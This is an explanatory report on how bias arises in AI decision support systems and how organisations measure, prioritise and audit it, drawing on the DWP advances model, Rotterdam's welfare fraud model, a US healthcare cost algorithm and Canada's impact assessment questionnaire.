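# Bias in AI decision support: how organisations prioritise, audit and correct it

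## What counts as bias in a decision support system?

A decision support system is software whose score, ranking, flag or summary informs a decision that a person formally makes. Benefit offices use such systems to choose which claims to check, employers to sort job applications, and lenders to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Many are statistical models trained on past cases. Others are language models, which summarise a file or compare a CV with a job description. Either kind can leave some groups worse off than others, often without anyone intending it. Researchers, campaigners and officials all call this bias, but they mean different things by the word, which causes much of the public argument about particular systems.

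For example, a benefit office might receive 1,000 claims in a month. A model uses the details on each claim form to produce a score, which estimates the probability that the claim is invalid, perhaps because the claimant left out some income. Staff check the claims with high scores by requesting and reading documents, then decide whether to pay. The office pays the remaining claims without a check.

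Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run a system much like this since around 2022, according to Counsel's *Good decision making*. It covers advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, which new claimants can request if they cannot pay their bills before their first regular payment. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, according to the tool's official record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. High-risk requests go to a member of staff, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines them. That person does not see the score and does not know whether the model made the referral, because DWP mixes in requests from a control group. DWP withholds the number of requests it scores, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch puts it at almost a million a year in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at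 Risk*.

### Support and automation

In a fully automated process, the system's output is the decision. For example, the system might refuse every claim above a certain score without anyone reviewing the claim. UK data protection law sets extra conditions for such decisions when they have significant effects. Under the regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. ICO's *What is ADM* uses an insurance example to distinguish such decisions from profiling. An insurer that works out how risky a customer is has only profiled them, but it makes an automated decision if it then uses the score to set the price and no person plays a meaningful part.

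Human involvement in a decision is not meaningful just because a person signs off at the end. Kupor (2026), director of the US Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, tells agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that the inquiry is "functional, not formal", meaning they should ask where the justification for the decision actually comes from. The software has supported a decision if an official reads the application and reaches a conclusion from it, but has in effect made the decision if the official's reasons merely restate the software's.

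Many organisations seem to be on the wrong side of this line without knowing it. The UK regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who use automated recruitment tools are likely relying on solely automated decisions, as Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports. A process can also be support for some people and automation for others. DWP stresses that a human always decides on the requests that its model refers, yet it also describes requests that no control picks out as "approved automatically". A person decides only on one side of the cut-off. (Even there, a reviewer may trust a flag too much or too little.)

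### Where organisations use these systems

The *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, a 2020 UK government study that the AI Standards Hub catalogues, focused on recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. The US government's longer list of sensitive areas, which Kupor quotes, includes education, housing, insurance, credit, employment, health and access to public services.

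The best current count of AI decision support comes from the inventories that US federal agencies must keep. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them (12.3%) as "high-impact". The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of these, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. The figure of 445 probably undercounts decision support, because a use is high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision, and a tool that merely informs one can be excluded. Brookings found that agencies had downgraded 32 uses since 2024, more than half of them for this reason. The inventories are also self-reported and leave out private lenders, insurers and employers.

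### From a score to a flag

The benefit office can use a score only once someone picks a threshold, the score at which a claim gets checked. The number of checks that staff can do in a month often determines the threshold. Suppose the office sets it at 0.2, so that the model flags any claim with at least an estimated one-in-five chance of being invalid, and 240 of the 1,000 claims reach it. Suppose also that we know whether every claim is valid, which a real office never does because it checks only some of them. Each claim then falls into one of four cells.

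| | Claim is invalid | Claim is valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 (correct flags) | 180 (wrong flags) | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 (missed) | 720 (rightly left alone) | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Almost every statistic in the debate about fairness is one of these numbers divided by another. In *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter for public policy analysts, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani point out that the denominator distinguishes these statistics.

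| Rate | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all claims that are invalid | 100 ÷ 1,000 | 10% |
| Selection rate | Share of all claims that the model flags | 240 ÷ 1,000 | 24% |
| False positive rate | Share of valid claims that the model flags | 180 ÷ 900 | 20% |
| False negative rate | Share of invalid claims that the model misses | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
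| Precision | Share of flagged claims that are invalid | 60 ÷ 240 | 25% |

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. The 180 honest claimants who were flagged are 20% of all honest claimants, which is the false positive rate, but 75% of all flagged claimants, so precision is 25%. An office could make itself look better by reporting only the false positive rate.

A model with 25% precision can still be useful. If staff picked claims at random, they would find an invalid one 10% of the time, so the model makes each check two and a half times as productive. DWP makes the same sort of comparison for its own model and gets 2.9, according to its July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The ratio alone doesn't show the model's precision, because 2.9 would fit a rise from 3% to 8.7% as well as one from 30% to 87%.

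Lowering the threshold catches more of the 40 missed claims but sends more honest people through a check, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the model separates valid from invalid claims perfectly.

### What a flag does to the person

Now divide the 1,000 claimants into two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 800 | 200 |
| Flagged | 160 | 80 |
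| Correct flags | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 40% |
| Precision | 25% | 25% |

The model's results show a disparity, meaning a measured difference between groups in a system's outputs or errors. The model flags people in group B twice as often as people in group A. Although its flags are equally reliable in both groups, 60 of the 200 people in group B (30%) go through a check they did not need, compared with 15% in group A.

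Which errors matter most depends on what an organisation does with the people its system flags. Rodolfa and colleagues distinguish punitive uses, such as deciding whom to refuse bail, from assistive ones, such as deciding who should get a food subsidy. False positives deserve most attention in punitive uses, because they harm people who were wrongly flagged. In assistive uses, the main concern is false negatives, since the system may overlook people who need help.

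Auditors cannot tell from the table alone which group the system disadvantages, because the numbers are the same however the benefit office uses the score. If a flag leads to an investigation, group B carries twice the burden and has the grievance. If the office instead treats a high score as a sign that someone is struggling with the form, and sends an adviser, group B gets twice as much help and group A has the grievance. A wrong flag then wastes an hour of the adviser's time, while each of the 40 missed claimants files a bad claim without help.

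The burden varies a good deal even among punitive uses. DWP reports that requests for an advance that its model referred and staff then approved took a median of one day longer to pay than requests no fraud control flagged. That delay is mild compared with a night in jail, but the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and people ask for an advance because they cannot wait for their money.

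### From disparity to bias

In this report, bias means a systematic disparity that someone attributes to the system or its use and judges unjustified by a stated standard. The standard is necessary because measuring a disparity does not show whether it is justified. Any definition of fairness "encodes social goals in mathematical formalism", in the words of *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a survey of the technical literature, and it has no meaning outside the setting where people use the model.

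DWP's assessment shows how much the choice of definition matters. For each group, analysts calculated how likely the model was to refer a request, relative to a comparison group, and then how likely a referral was to be correct. A referral counted as correct if a member of staff declined the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct | DWP's reading |
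|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

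To judge the size of a disparity, DWP borrowed the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 0.80 of another group's. DWP calls any ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 "notable". To judge fairness, it asked whether a group's two ratios, one for how often it is referred and one for how often those referrals are correct, move in the same direction. On this view, a higher referral rate is acceptable if the referrals are also correct more often.

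That standard is defensible but loose, and three of the verdicts in the table are reversed under another standard, predictive parity. It requires equal precision across groups, here within DWP's own margin of 0.80 to 1.25. Non-UK nationals pass, since their ratio of 0.97 is statistically indistinguishable from 1, although DWP lists nationality among the disparities it wants to reduce. Couples fail, because a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single claimant. DWP counts this as a "good" outcome because both of the couples' ratios are below 1. Claimants who reported an illness also fail, at 0.55, and DWP passed them for the same reason. Under demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, non-UK nationals would also fail. The long dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, was likewise about which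 standard to apply.

The case for calling the system biased is strongest for claimants aged 55 to 65. The model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but the referrals were little more than half as likely to be correct, so greater accuracy cannot explain the extra checks. DWP accepts that the model is working less well than expected for this age group and has said it will retrain the model. The figure of 49.24 for people over 65 is more striking but weaker evidence, because they made up 0.1% of the data.

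DWP concluded overall that there are "minimal concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact". Its best argument is that checking nobody would leave public money open to theft, while checking everybody would put every claimant through what a minority now goes through. Fraud is unevenly spread across types of claim, so any model that finds it will refer some groups more than others, and a person reviews each referral before anyone loses an advance. Big Brother Watch, drawing on internal documents, calls the same model "riddled with algorithmic bias". Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* used the word "bias" when reporting on an earlier analysis, from February 2024, in which DWP had seen no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. The critics' best argument, which does not depend on disputing the ratios in the table, is that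 an honest claimant should not face more suspicion because of what other people in the same group have done, and that a good average yield does not justify that suspicion.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Whether a disparity is unlawful is a separate question, which in Britain is decided under the *Equality Act 2010*. The Act protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of such a characteristic, as the benefit office would if it set a lower threshold for foreign claimants. Acas, the workplace advice body, explains that indirect discrimination occurs when a rule applies to everyone equally but leaves people with a particular protected characteristic worse off. For example, if the model raised the score of anyone who had recently moved house, it would flag recent migrants more often if they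 moved more than other claimants.

Organisations can defend themselves against a claim of indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, so the dispute is usually about whether the rule is proportionate, which again depends on how well the flags work and how much they burden the people flagged. Direct discrimination has no such general defence, except when it is based on age.

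DWP's model refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. The IMA (2026), the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, asked whether the model uses nationality and was assured that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor". Outsiders cannot check this because the evidence is classified. If the assurance is right, the legal issue is more likely to be indirect discrimination than direct. DWP's statisticians treat this figure separately on the ground that nationality is not a protected characteristic. That is hard to reconcile with section 9 of the Equality Act 2010, which includes nationality in its definition of race.

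American lawyers speak of disparate treatment and disparate impact, which correspond closely to direct and indirect discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 contains the rules on disparate impact in employment. According to the National Law Review, a worker first identifies a practice that causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

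The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the prohibition on disparate impact. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency responsible for Title VII, told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department dropped the prohibition from its regulations (Dorsey & Whitney, 2025). A rule ending the use of disparate impact under the main fair-lending statute took effect on July 21, 2026, but opponents are challenging it in court (Consumer Finance Monitor). By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

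The Justice Department argued in June 2026 that an employer who is liable for unequal outcomes, whatever its intentions, has a reason to hire by race to avoid them, so a rule against discrimination ends up producing it. The counterargument is especially strong for software. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, claims under the new lending rule will need evidence of intent, such as emails and other documents. A model that learned a pattern from old records has no intentions to document. If only intent counts, a lender could reject one group at twice the rate of another, for reasons that don't predict repayment, and a court would have no evidence to examine.

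The June opinion does not change the statute for employers. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. A rejected applicant can therefore still bring a disparate impact claim over a hiring tool.

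## Where does the bias come from?

A disparity can enter at any stage of an AI system's life. Someone decides what the system should predict, staff create the records that developers train it on, developers choose its inputs, and managers set the decision threshold. The system may also change after launch. An applicant who brings a disparate impact claim over a hiring tool has to identify the practice that caused the disparity, which can be hard when it could have entered at any of these stages. Several causes can also operate in the same system, so fixing one may leave much of the disparity in place.

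### The choice of label

Developers train a model on past cases, each with some details about a person and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Organisations often have no record of what they care about, such as how much help a patient needs, so developers use a similar recorded outcome as the label.

The best-documented example of this going wrong comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of American patients reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. It examined commercial software that picks patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had the software's inputs, label and scores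 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. A score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score in the top 45% prompted a doctor to consider enrolling them.

To measure need, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. They also looked at test results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The test results also showed worse health among Black patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

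The developers had left race out of the inputs. The disparity came from the label, which was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were.

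Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and that discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system also contribute. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Consistent with these explanations, Black patients in the study had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

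The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next Black patient in line was no sicker than the White patient they would replace. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures how large the gap was, but a better model would probably not achieve it, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year in question, which no model could know in advance, and never brought in a sick White patient from below the cut-off.

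The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their label, then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

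Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which is the best argument for the original label if the programme exists to save money. Cost is also well recorded, the programme was partly meant to reduce it, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted it. The researchers reply that these programmes do not cut costs overall and work by preventing medical crises, so even an organisation that cares only about money should predict avoidable costs.

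*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional validity test would not have caught the problem, because cost would have passed as a reliable measure. Doctors also corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

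Inputs can have the same defect as labels. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. All three are signs that a patient sees doctors often, but none is relevant to stroke.

### Records of earlier decisions

Many labels record what an official did, which may differ from what the person being assessed did. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing models predict recorded crime, which depends partly on where police look. Hiring models predict past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, so if managers marked women down, an accurate model will mark them down too.

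Rotterdam's welfare fraud model shows in detail how bias arises. The Dutch city used the model, which the consultancy Accenture helped to build, from 2017 to 2021 to help decide which of about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model ranked everyone, and the city investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some people only had to produce documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits, during which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code from the city, which also accidentally disclosed the training data.

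Gemeente Rotterdam's own report on the project, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), refers to benefit fraud in its title, but the model predicted a broader label, "unlawfulness". The project team chose this label because it could not always establish from the records whether someone had meant to cheat. A case counted as unlawful if an investigation ended with the city reclaiming money, or stopping or adjusting the benefit. Someone who misunderstood a form therefore got the same label as someone who hid a salary.

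The team also found that investigations had altered the records. An early version of the model learned that people living outside Rotterdam, for example in Breda or Suriname, were much more likely to have an unlawful claim. Most likely, investigators had discovered where these people really lived and then corrected their addresses. The team had to reconstruct what the city had known about each person just before the investigation began.

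### People nobody investigated

Rotterdam knew the outcome only for people it had investigated. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, which arises whenever a decision determines whose outcome an organisation sees. A bank, for instance, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had an unlawful claim, according to Lighthouse Reports, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. Some people were in the data because of anonymous tips, and others because of themed investigations of a particular group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Selecting people in these ways can create a false pattern even if no investigator is prejudiced. If tips uncover more unlawful claims than themed investigations do, and more of the tips are about women, the model will associate being a woman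 with unlawful claims, even if women and men break the rules equally often.

A footnote in the city's report suggests another distortion. If the city had investigated someone several times, the team used the first investigation that found something. A person investigated four times therefore had four chances of being labelled "unlawful", while most people had one.

Selective labels also made the model look better than it was. In an early test on past investigations, 90% of the 500 highest-scoring cases were unlawful. In the 2017 pilot, which used current recipients, investigators found a problem in about 40% of 151 high-scoring cases, compared with 30% in a randomly chosen control group. The 90% and 40% figures are not strictly comparable, because the pilot used a later version of the model and a narrower definition of a problem. Still, much of the drop is what one would expect when a model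 goes from scoring people someone already suspected to scoring everyone else.

Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, a trade press article on the findings of Rotterdam's audit office, says it would have been more correct to use data on all recipients. But the city had no outcomes for people it had never investigated. The practical remedy is to investigate a random sample and train the model on the results. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) says the city planned to do this for a successor model.

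### Groups with too few records

A model can also be unreliable for a group because the training data contain few of its members. In Rotterdam, the training data included 52 people under 27. This age group made up about 7% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880 of them.

Age was the most important input, and being young raised the score. When Lighthouse Reports changed only people's ages, the average score rose from 0.45 to as much as 0.559. Young people may have had more unlawful claims, but 52 cases, selected in unknown ways, are very weak evidence for that.

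### Why deleting the characteristic is not enough

Removing the protected characteristic from the data is a common response to bias, but it fails when other inputs are proxies, which carry information about the characteristic without naming it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the approach naive for this reason.

The imaginary benefit office from the previous section, which has 800 claimants in group A and 200 in group B, shows how it fails. Suppose that 10% of claims are invalid in both groups, and that moving house has no effect on whether a claim is valid. In the past, however, staff checked group B's claims more closely, so they found all the invalid claims there but only half of those in group A.

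| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently moved house | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| Recorded as invalid | 8 (5%) | 12 (10%) | 20 (7.1%) |
| Did not move | 640 | 80 | 720 |
| Recorded as invalid | 32 (5%) | 8 (10%) | 40 (5.6%) |

Developers now train a model on these records without group labels. It uses only the last column, where people who moved have more invalid claims, so it gives them a higher score. If the office checks everyone who moved, it checks 60% of group B and 20% of group A. The flags are also useless, because the true share of invalid claims is 10% both among people who moved and among everyone else.

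Deleting the characteristic did help a little. If group membership had been an input, the model would have scored everyone in group B higher than anyone in group A, and the same 280 checks would have covered all of group B and only 10% of group A.

Language was the strongest proxy for ethnicity that Lighthouse Reports could find among the 315 inputs to Rotterdam's model. About 20 inputs concerned the languages people spoke or how good their Dutch was. To test their effect, the journalists made two copies of the training data that were identical except that everyone spoke Dutch well in the first and badly in the second. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people in the second copy. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy and that the city had too few safeguards against this.

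The language inputs could have been real predictors, because the label counted honest mistakes. Welfare recipients must report changes in their income and living situation, and those who read Dutch poorly may well make more mistakes when they do. Lighthouse could not test this because the city withheld the outcomes. It also acknowledges that equal flagging rates would ignore any real differences between groups. But if poor Dutch leads to mistakes, that is a better reason to offer someone help with the forms than to send an investigator. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights has also concluded that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Rotterdam eventually agreed that the language inputs were unacceptable, although it pointed out that some Dutch-born residents have low literacy too.

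For the successor model, the city planned to exclude any input whose correlation with a protected characteristic was 0.3 or higher, and to look more closely at those between 0.25 and 0.3. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This rule would remove the obvious proxies, but it tests inputs one at a time. Ten inputs that are uncorrelated with one another, each with a correlation of 0.2 with migrant origin, would all pass. Together they would have a correlation of about 0.63 with it (the square root of 10 × 0.2²). As a second safeguard, the city planned to compare the people the model selected with the whole welfare population. Gemeente Rotterdam told its council that it had paused development, and the city never used the new model.

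### Direct use of nationality

Sometimes a model uses the characteristic itself as an input instead of a proxy. Rotterdam's model used age and gender directly. The best-known Dutch case is the childcare benefits affair, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families, most of them from migrant backgrounds, of cheating. The affair brought down the government in 2021, as Global Voices' *Undertones* recounts.

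A machine learning model was one of the methods used to choose which parents to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports, the Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the model for using, among other things, whether a recipient was a Dutch national. Dutch equal treatment law covers nationality. A benefit office may need to know someone's residence status to decide whether they qualify, but that is different from treating foreign nationality as a sign of likely fraud.

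Lighthouse says the extent of the model's role in the affair remains unclear, so the common description of it as a scandal about AI may be an overstatement. Removing nationality from the inputs would have stopped the model from using it directly, but language, address or family circumstances could still have acted as proxies.

### The threshold

A threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in treatment. When Lighthouse changed only people's gender in the Rotterdam data, women's average score was almost 0.02 higher than men's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top 10%, the group that the city investigated. If many people score close to the threshold, even a small increase pushes a lot of them over it.

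The journalists also gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother. More than 26% of them scored above the threshold Lighthouse had calculated from the training data. With a lower threshold, closer to the one the city probably used, the figure was nearly 50%. Since the threshold often depends on how many checks staff can do, a change in staffing can alter a disparity even if the model stays the same.

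### Changes after launch

A system's flags can affect the data that developers later use to retrain it. Suppose the benefit office checks only the 280 people who moved house, does so thoroughly this time, and records every unchecked claim as valid. It finds 28 invalid claims, 16 in group A and 12 in group B. Its records now show that 2% of claims in group A and 6% in group B are invalid, although the true figure is still 10% in both. A model trained on these records would associate moving house with invalid claims even more strongly.

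Rotterdam retrained its model every year, partly on the results of investigations that the model had prompted. It also used results from random checks, which weaken this feedback because they also cover people with low scores. Only 70% of the inputs in the 2017–2018 model were still used in 2020–2021, so a test of one version is weak evidence about the next. The city says it changed the inputs four times, then suspended the model in 2021 because internal tests had found bias that it could not remove.

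### How language models acquire bias

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The label, or correct answer, is whatever word the author wrote. If authors write "she" more often than "he" after mentioning a nurse, a model that predicts well will also give "she" a higher probability. The model learns to associate groups with jobs, crimes or abilities in the same way, whether those associations reflect real differences, old prejudices or what people choose to write about. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier language systems that associated men with "computer programmer" and women with "homemaker".

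Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings, often by people, of the model's own answers. This stage can reduce bias, for instance if raters mark down answers that contain stereotypes. But ratings are also labels, and they reflect the raters' preferences. If raters prefer confident, idiomatic prose, the model may learn to favour applicants who write that way, which puts people working in a second language at a disadvantage. A model can also learn to avoid stating a stereotype that still affects how it scores CVs, so testers compare its scores for CVs that differ only in the name.

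An organisation can add bias of its own. If an employer trains a language model further on its past hiring decisions, the model may pick up whatever preferences its managers had. Removing names from CVs may not prevent this, because schools, clubs and languages can each be a proxy for traits such as gender or ethnicity.

The case file may be biased before any model processes it. Rotterdam's inputs included caseworkers' subjective assessments of recipients, even comments on their appearance. In early tests, the project team also gave the models counts of about 1,400 common words in caseworkers' notes, but this did not improve their predictions. A modern language model could summarise the same notes fluently, and an official who read only the summary might not be able to tell facts about the claimant from a caseworker's opinions.

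## Which systems and harms do organisations check first?

Because bias can enter a system at many stages, a thorough check needs specialist time, data on outcomes and often the vendor's cooperation. A large public body may run hundreds of systems and cannot check them all this thoroughly. Under most official schemes for deciding where to start, staff first list the systems in use, then rank them by how much each decision matters and how many people it reaches, and finally choose which groups and harms to test in the highest-ranked systems.

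Ranking systems by stakes can give a different order from ranking them by reach. Suppose the benefit office also has a tool that decides the order in which staff answer 1,000 emails a month, and another that recommends five claimants a month for prosecution. The email tool affects 200 times as many people, but the prosecution tool should probably be checked first, since a mistaken recommendation could leave someone with a criminal record.

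### Listing the systems

An organisation can only rank the systems it knows about, so its priorities depend heavily on which systems it counts. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the federal rules on automated decisions cover about 97 institutions and any tool that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, whether or not the tool uses AI. This includes tools that produce fraud scores, summarise a claimant's file or filter CVs.

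Even this definition has gaps. The tax agency is exempt under its own statute, and systems from before April 2020 are exempt until someone significantly modifies them. Retraining a model is not a significant modification if the model still works much the same way. Departments have to judge that for themselves, which is probably not always easy. Rotterdam's welfare model, for example, lost 30% of its inputs over three years of retraining.

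Canada also publishes a register of its government's AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of how departments describe these systems, counts 409 across 42 departments and agencies. Most governments publish far less. Only 18% of countries require disclosure of government AI systems, the worst result on any measure in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). The Netherlands is an exception. It has a public register of algorithms and requires an assessment of how each one affects fundamental rights.

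New York City has struggled to compile a full list. State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli audited the city's use of AI in 2023 and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". In a follow-up, covered in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), DiNapoli's office found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the 2023 recommendations. It still has no complete inventory and relies on agencies to report their own tools. Risk assessments are voluntary. If an agency doesn't think of its scoring software as AI and leaves it out, nobody rates the risk or chooses groups to test. The people it scores cannot easily raise the alarm either, because the city has no formal process for complaints about AI. (The city's law on bias audits of hiring tools is a separate measure.)

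The city replies that its March 2026 annual report listed a record number of tools. Agencies may be reporting better or using more AI, and nobody can tell which without a complete inventory. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which the City Council ordered to evaluate tools and handle complaints, was due by June. Route Fifty reports that the city had set aside money for six posts but had announced nothing further.

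An unlisted system can run for years without being challenged. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and scrutinised some more than others. According to *When is a decision automated*, the practice was unknown until two campaigning organisations challenged it in 2020.

### Canada's questionnaire, worked through

Canada sorts its decision systems with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a compulsory questionnaire. Officials complete it when they start designing a system and again before launch, then publish the result. Each answer about risk can add points. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the total as a percentage of the maximum puts the system in one of four levels, from Level I (up to 25%) to Level IV (76% or more). Systems at higher levels are subject to more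 requirements.

One published form, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a model used in unemployment insurance. When new information arrives about a claim, such as a corrected record from an employer, staff recalculate the benefit. There have been about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether each one would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department closes files with no predicted change, apart from random spot checks and cases where the claimant gets in touch, and officers concentrate on the rest. The department describes the worst case as a claimant who was owed more money but whose benefit the model predicted would not change.

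The model's risk score was 30.

| Part of the form | Points | Maximum | Answers that scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | 27 | Service would be late or inefficient without the system |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 | None |
| Decision | 1 | 7 | Concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | 42 | Partial automation (2); effects reversible (1) and brief (1); little or no impact in five areas (1 each) |
| Data | 18 | 44 | Personal information (4) that directly affects the person (2); several sources (4); links to other IT systems (4); four smaller items (1 each) |
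| Total | 30 | 126 | |

The maximums come from an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which closely matches this form. Using those maximums, the model scored 24%, just inside Level I. The department also earned 29 of 46 points for precautions such as keeping an audit trail. If it had earned 80% of the available points, it could have deducted 15% from its risk score.

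At Level I, the department did not have to notify claimants about the model or have an outside expert review it. It could also skip Gender-based Analysis Plus, the government's standard study of how a policy affects people of different sexes, ages and backgrounds. It did have to publish a general explanation of how the model works. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must also test systems at every level for unintended bias before launch, but at a low level fewer outsiders see whether the testing was done well.

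At Level II and above, at least one qualified expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary. At Level III and above, a person must make the final decision. Level IV systems also need at least two expert reviewers and approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

Another three points would have raised the unemployment insurance model's score to 26%, putting it in Level II and requiring a peer review. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a closely related model, which the department used once to clear a backlog of old claims, included three points because officials said the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. On the later form, for the same benefit, they said it was not. The earlier model was rated Level II with only 27 points, presumably because that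 version of the form had a lower maximum.

The earlier form also gives a better idea of the harm. The department estimated that claimants whose files it wrongly closed would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. It put the chance of a change in benefit at around 10% and said the model was 90% accurate at identifying claims with no change. If the 10% refers to all the old claims, closing every file unread would also have been right about 90% of the time.

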